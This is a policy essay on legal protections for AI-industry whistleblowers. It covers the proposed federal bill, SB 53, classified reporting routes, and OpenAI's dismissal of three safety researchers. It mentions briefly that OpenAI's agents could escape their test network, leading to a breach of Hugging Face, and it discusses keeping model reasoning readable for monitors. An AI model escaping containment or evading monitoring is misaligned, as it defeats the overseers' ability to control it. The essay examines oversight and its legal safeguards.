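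Retaliation can be hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) proposes that courts presume retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the employer proves otherwise. An employee who expected to be fired for poor work could abuse this by filing a report first. But the company would normally have records of the poor work to show the court, and employees seldom have any record of their employer's motives.

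Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, and it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons have also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. If neither passes before this Congress ends in January 2027, somebody will have to reintroduce the protections.

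### Dangers that break no law

Suppose an OpenAI employee had noticed in June 2026 that the company's agents could escape their test network, and had warned a government agency. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether current law would have protected her. Federal protections for private-sector workers mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and a weak test network is not obviously one of them. SB 53 would have protected her only if she had foreseen a catastrophe, but the breach of Hugging Face that followed injured nobody. Most other state laws, though not New York's, protect only reports of illegal conduct.

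The federal bill would help because it covers a "substantial and specific danger" even if the danger is legal. Congress took the phrase from the law that protects federal employees, so courts have decades of experience with it. However, the bill protects reports of a *failure to appropriately respond* to such a danger, and Gitau and colleagues want to delete those words. With those words in place, the employee would have to show both that the danger was real and that the company's response was inadequate. OpenAI could have answered that it had isolated the test network, leaving a court to decide whether the isolation was good enough.

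The extra words may be meant to stop employees from reporting problems that the company is already fixing. But an employee often can't see what other teams are doing, and an unnecessary report takes up a few hours of an official's time. Deleting the words is probably right.

### When the danger is classified

Employees who learn of a danger from classified tests have fewer choices. SB 53 can't authorise them to give classified information to an uncleared state official, and the federal bill protects only "lawful" acts. They would have to report the danger to someone with clearance, such as the inspector general of the agency that ran the tests.

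Staff and contractors of US intelligence agencies can report an urgent concern to Congress through an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 the procedure stalled when the acting director of national intelligence withheld a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. The inspector general had found the complaint credible and urgent, but the committees received it about a month after he sent it to the acting director, and only once its existence had become public.

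Employees of AI developers may not have even this route. Federal law protects employees of government contractors who report a danger related to a contract, but a voluntary testing agreement with CAISI may not count as such a contract.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The best-known dispute of 2026 involved outside safety researchers, who are not on any of these lists of recipients. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

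*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal account carried by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI opened an investigation after The Information published leaked information about GPT-6 Astra's architecture on 1 September. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators suspected that Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, was the leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called all three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. Greenblatt denies giving The Information any confidential information.

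Greenblatt was campaigning for companies to keep models' reasoning readable, and METR had also hired him on contract to help analyse the Hugging Face logs. So a conversation between Korbak and him could be part of Korbak's job, a policy discussion, or a leak, depending on what they said.

The researchers say they never shared confidential information with outsiders. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it. Korbak says OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive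 message by mistake and reported it at once.

OpenAI says it fired the three researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found more than the researchers described in their open letter. It told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the three had broken, according to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*. METR declined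 to comment.

Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it. The deleted messages don't settle the matter. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice, and they do protect a chat if someone steals the phone, but they also erased evidence that might have cleared the researchers. OpenAI has published no evidence that anyone could test. A court would be a much better place to find out what happened than X, because a judge could order OpenAI to produce its investigation file, then read the sensitive parts in private.

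The dismissals may already be discouraging other employees, since Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with such groups, and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, calls those rules a key early test of the company. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to drop METR, but OpenAI included METR among the four assessors it announced in November.

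When Anthropic gave METR staff "employee-like access" in October, it told employees to share information with them except in certain categories, including model architectures. Employees now know what they may share, but if Anthropic built a model whose reasoning left no text to read, they couldn't tell METR why, because the explanation would involve the model's architecture.

### Is an outside evaluator a protected recipient?

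Current American law almost certainly doesn't protect employees who report risks to an outside evaluator. California's SB 53 covers reports to officials and to people inside the company. The proposed federal bill would also cover reports to "another individual working for the employer" who can investigate misconduct. An embedded assessor, such as METR at OpenAI, might claim to fit that description, but the claim is weak because METR is supposed to be independent of OpenAI. In the EU, a company may appoint an outside organisation to run its internal reporting channel, so a developer could make an evaluator a protected recipient there.

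The federal bill might still have helped the three researchers. Balesni had discussed his proposal to keep models' reasoning readable with a board member and a senior executive. If he reasonably believed that the company was ignoring a substantial and specific danger, the bill could have protected those conversations, though not his chats with Greenblatt. A court would then have had to decide whether the protected conversations contributed to his dismissal.

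Evaluators' staff have a similar problem because the bill protects people only against an employer that pays them. A METR researcher who discovered that a developer had misled a regulator would have no protection against that developer. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone to whom a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. Congress closed a gap like this in 2010, when it extended the whistleblower protections in a 2002 law on corporate fraud to employees of subsidiaries. Two senators had complained that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary.

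The law should also protect employees who speak to an assessor their company has admitted, as long as they stick to the subject of the assessment. These assessors have already signed NDAs and seen confidential material, so the extra risk of a leak is small. The protection shouldn't cover disclosures to other outside researchers, even ones the employee trusts, because the company would have no control over how they stored its secrets.

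### Would protection help thieves?

A developer might object that a thief could pose as a whistleblower. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than 1,000 confidential files about Google's AI hardware and software to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese companies. If Google had caught him early, he could have claimed to be collecting evidence of a danger.

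A whistleblower claim by Ding would probably have failed, because whistleblower laws protect people who report to listed recipients, and he had reported nothing to anyone. US trade-secret law also doesn't excuse employees who break into files they have no right to open. A spy has to deliver the secrets to a foreign government or company, and no whistleblower law protects that.

Honest but careless employees are a more realistic danger. Someone might copy training code to a home laptop to prove a point, and a hacker might steal it from there. The federal bill also lets employees report to any of the 535 voting members of Congress without requiring a secure channel, and some of those offices will be easy to hack.

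A safer design would send reports that contain sensitive details only to a few cleared officials with secure systems. The employee would describe the danger and say where the records are, and the officials would demand the records from the developer. The employee wouldn't have to copy anything, so the developer could still treat bulk copying as theft.

But if all those officials work for the president, the White House could suppress a report that embarrassed it, as nearly happened with the Ukraine complaint. Employees should therefore be able to report to either an inspector general or the cleared staff of a congressional committee, including the minority party's staff.

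Gitau and colleagues would go further and protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. This is a sensible last resort if the protection covers only disclosing that the danger exists and how large it is. An employee could then tell a newspaper that part of a model's reasoning leaves no text to monitor, but not how the company trained the model to reason that way.
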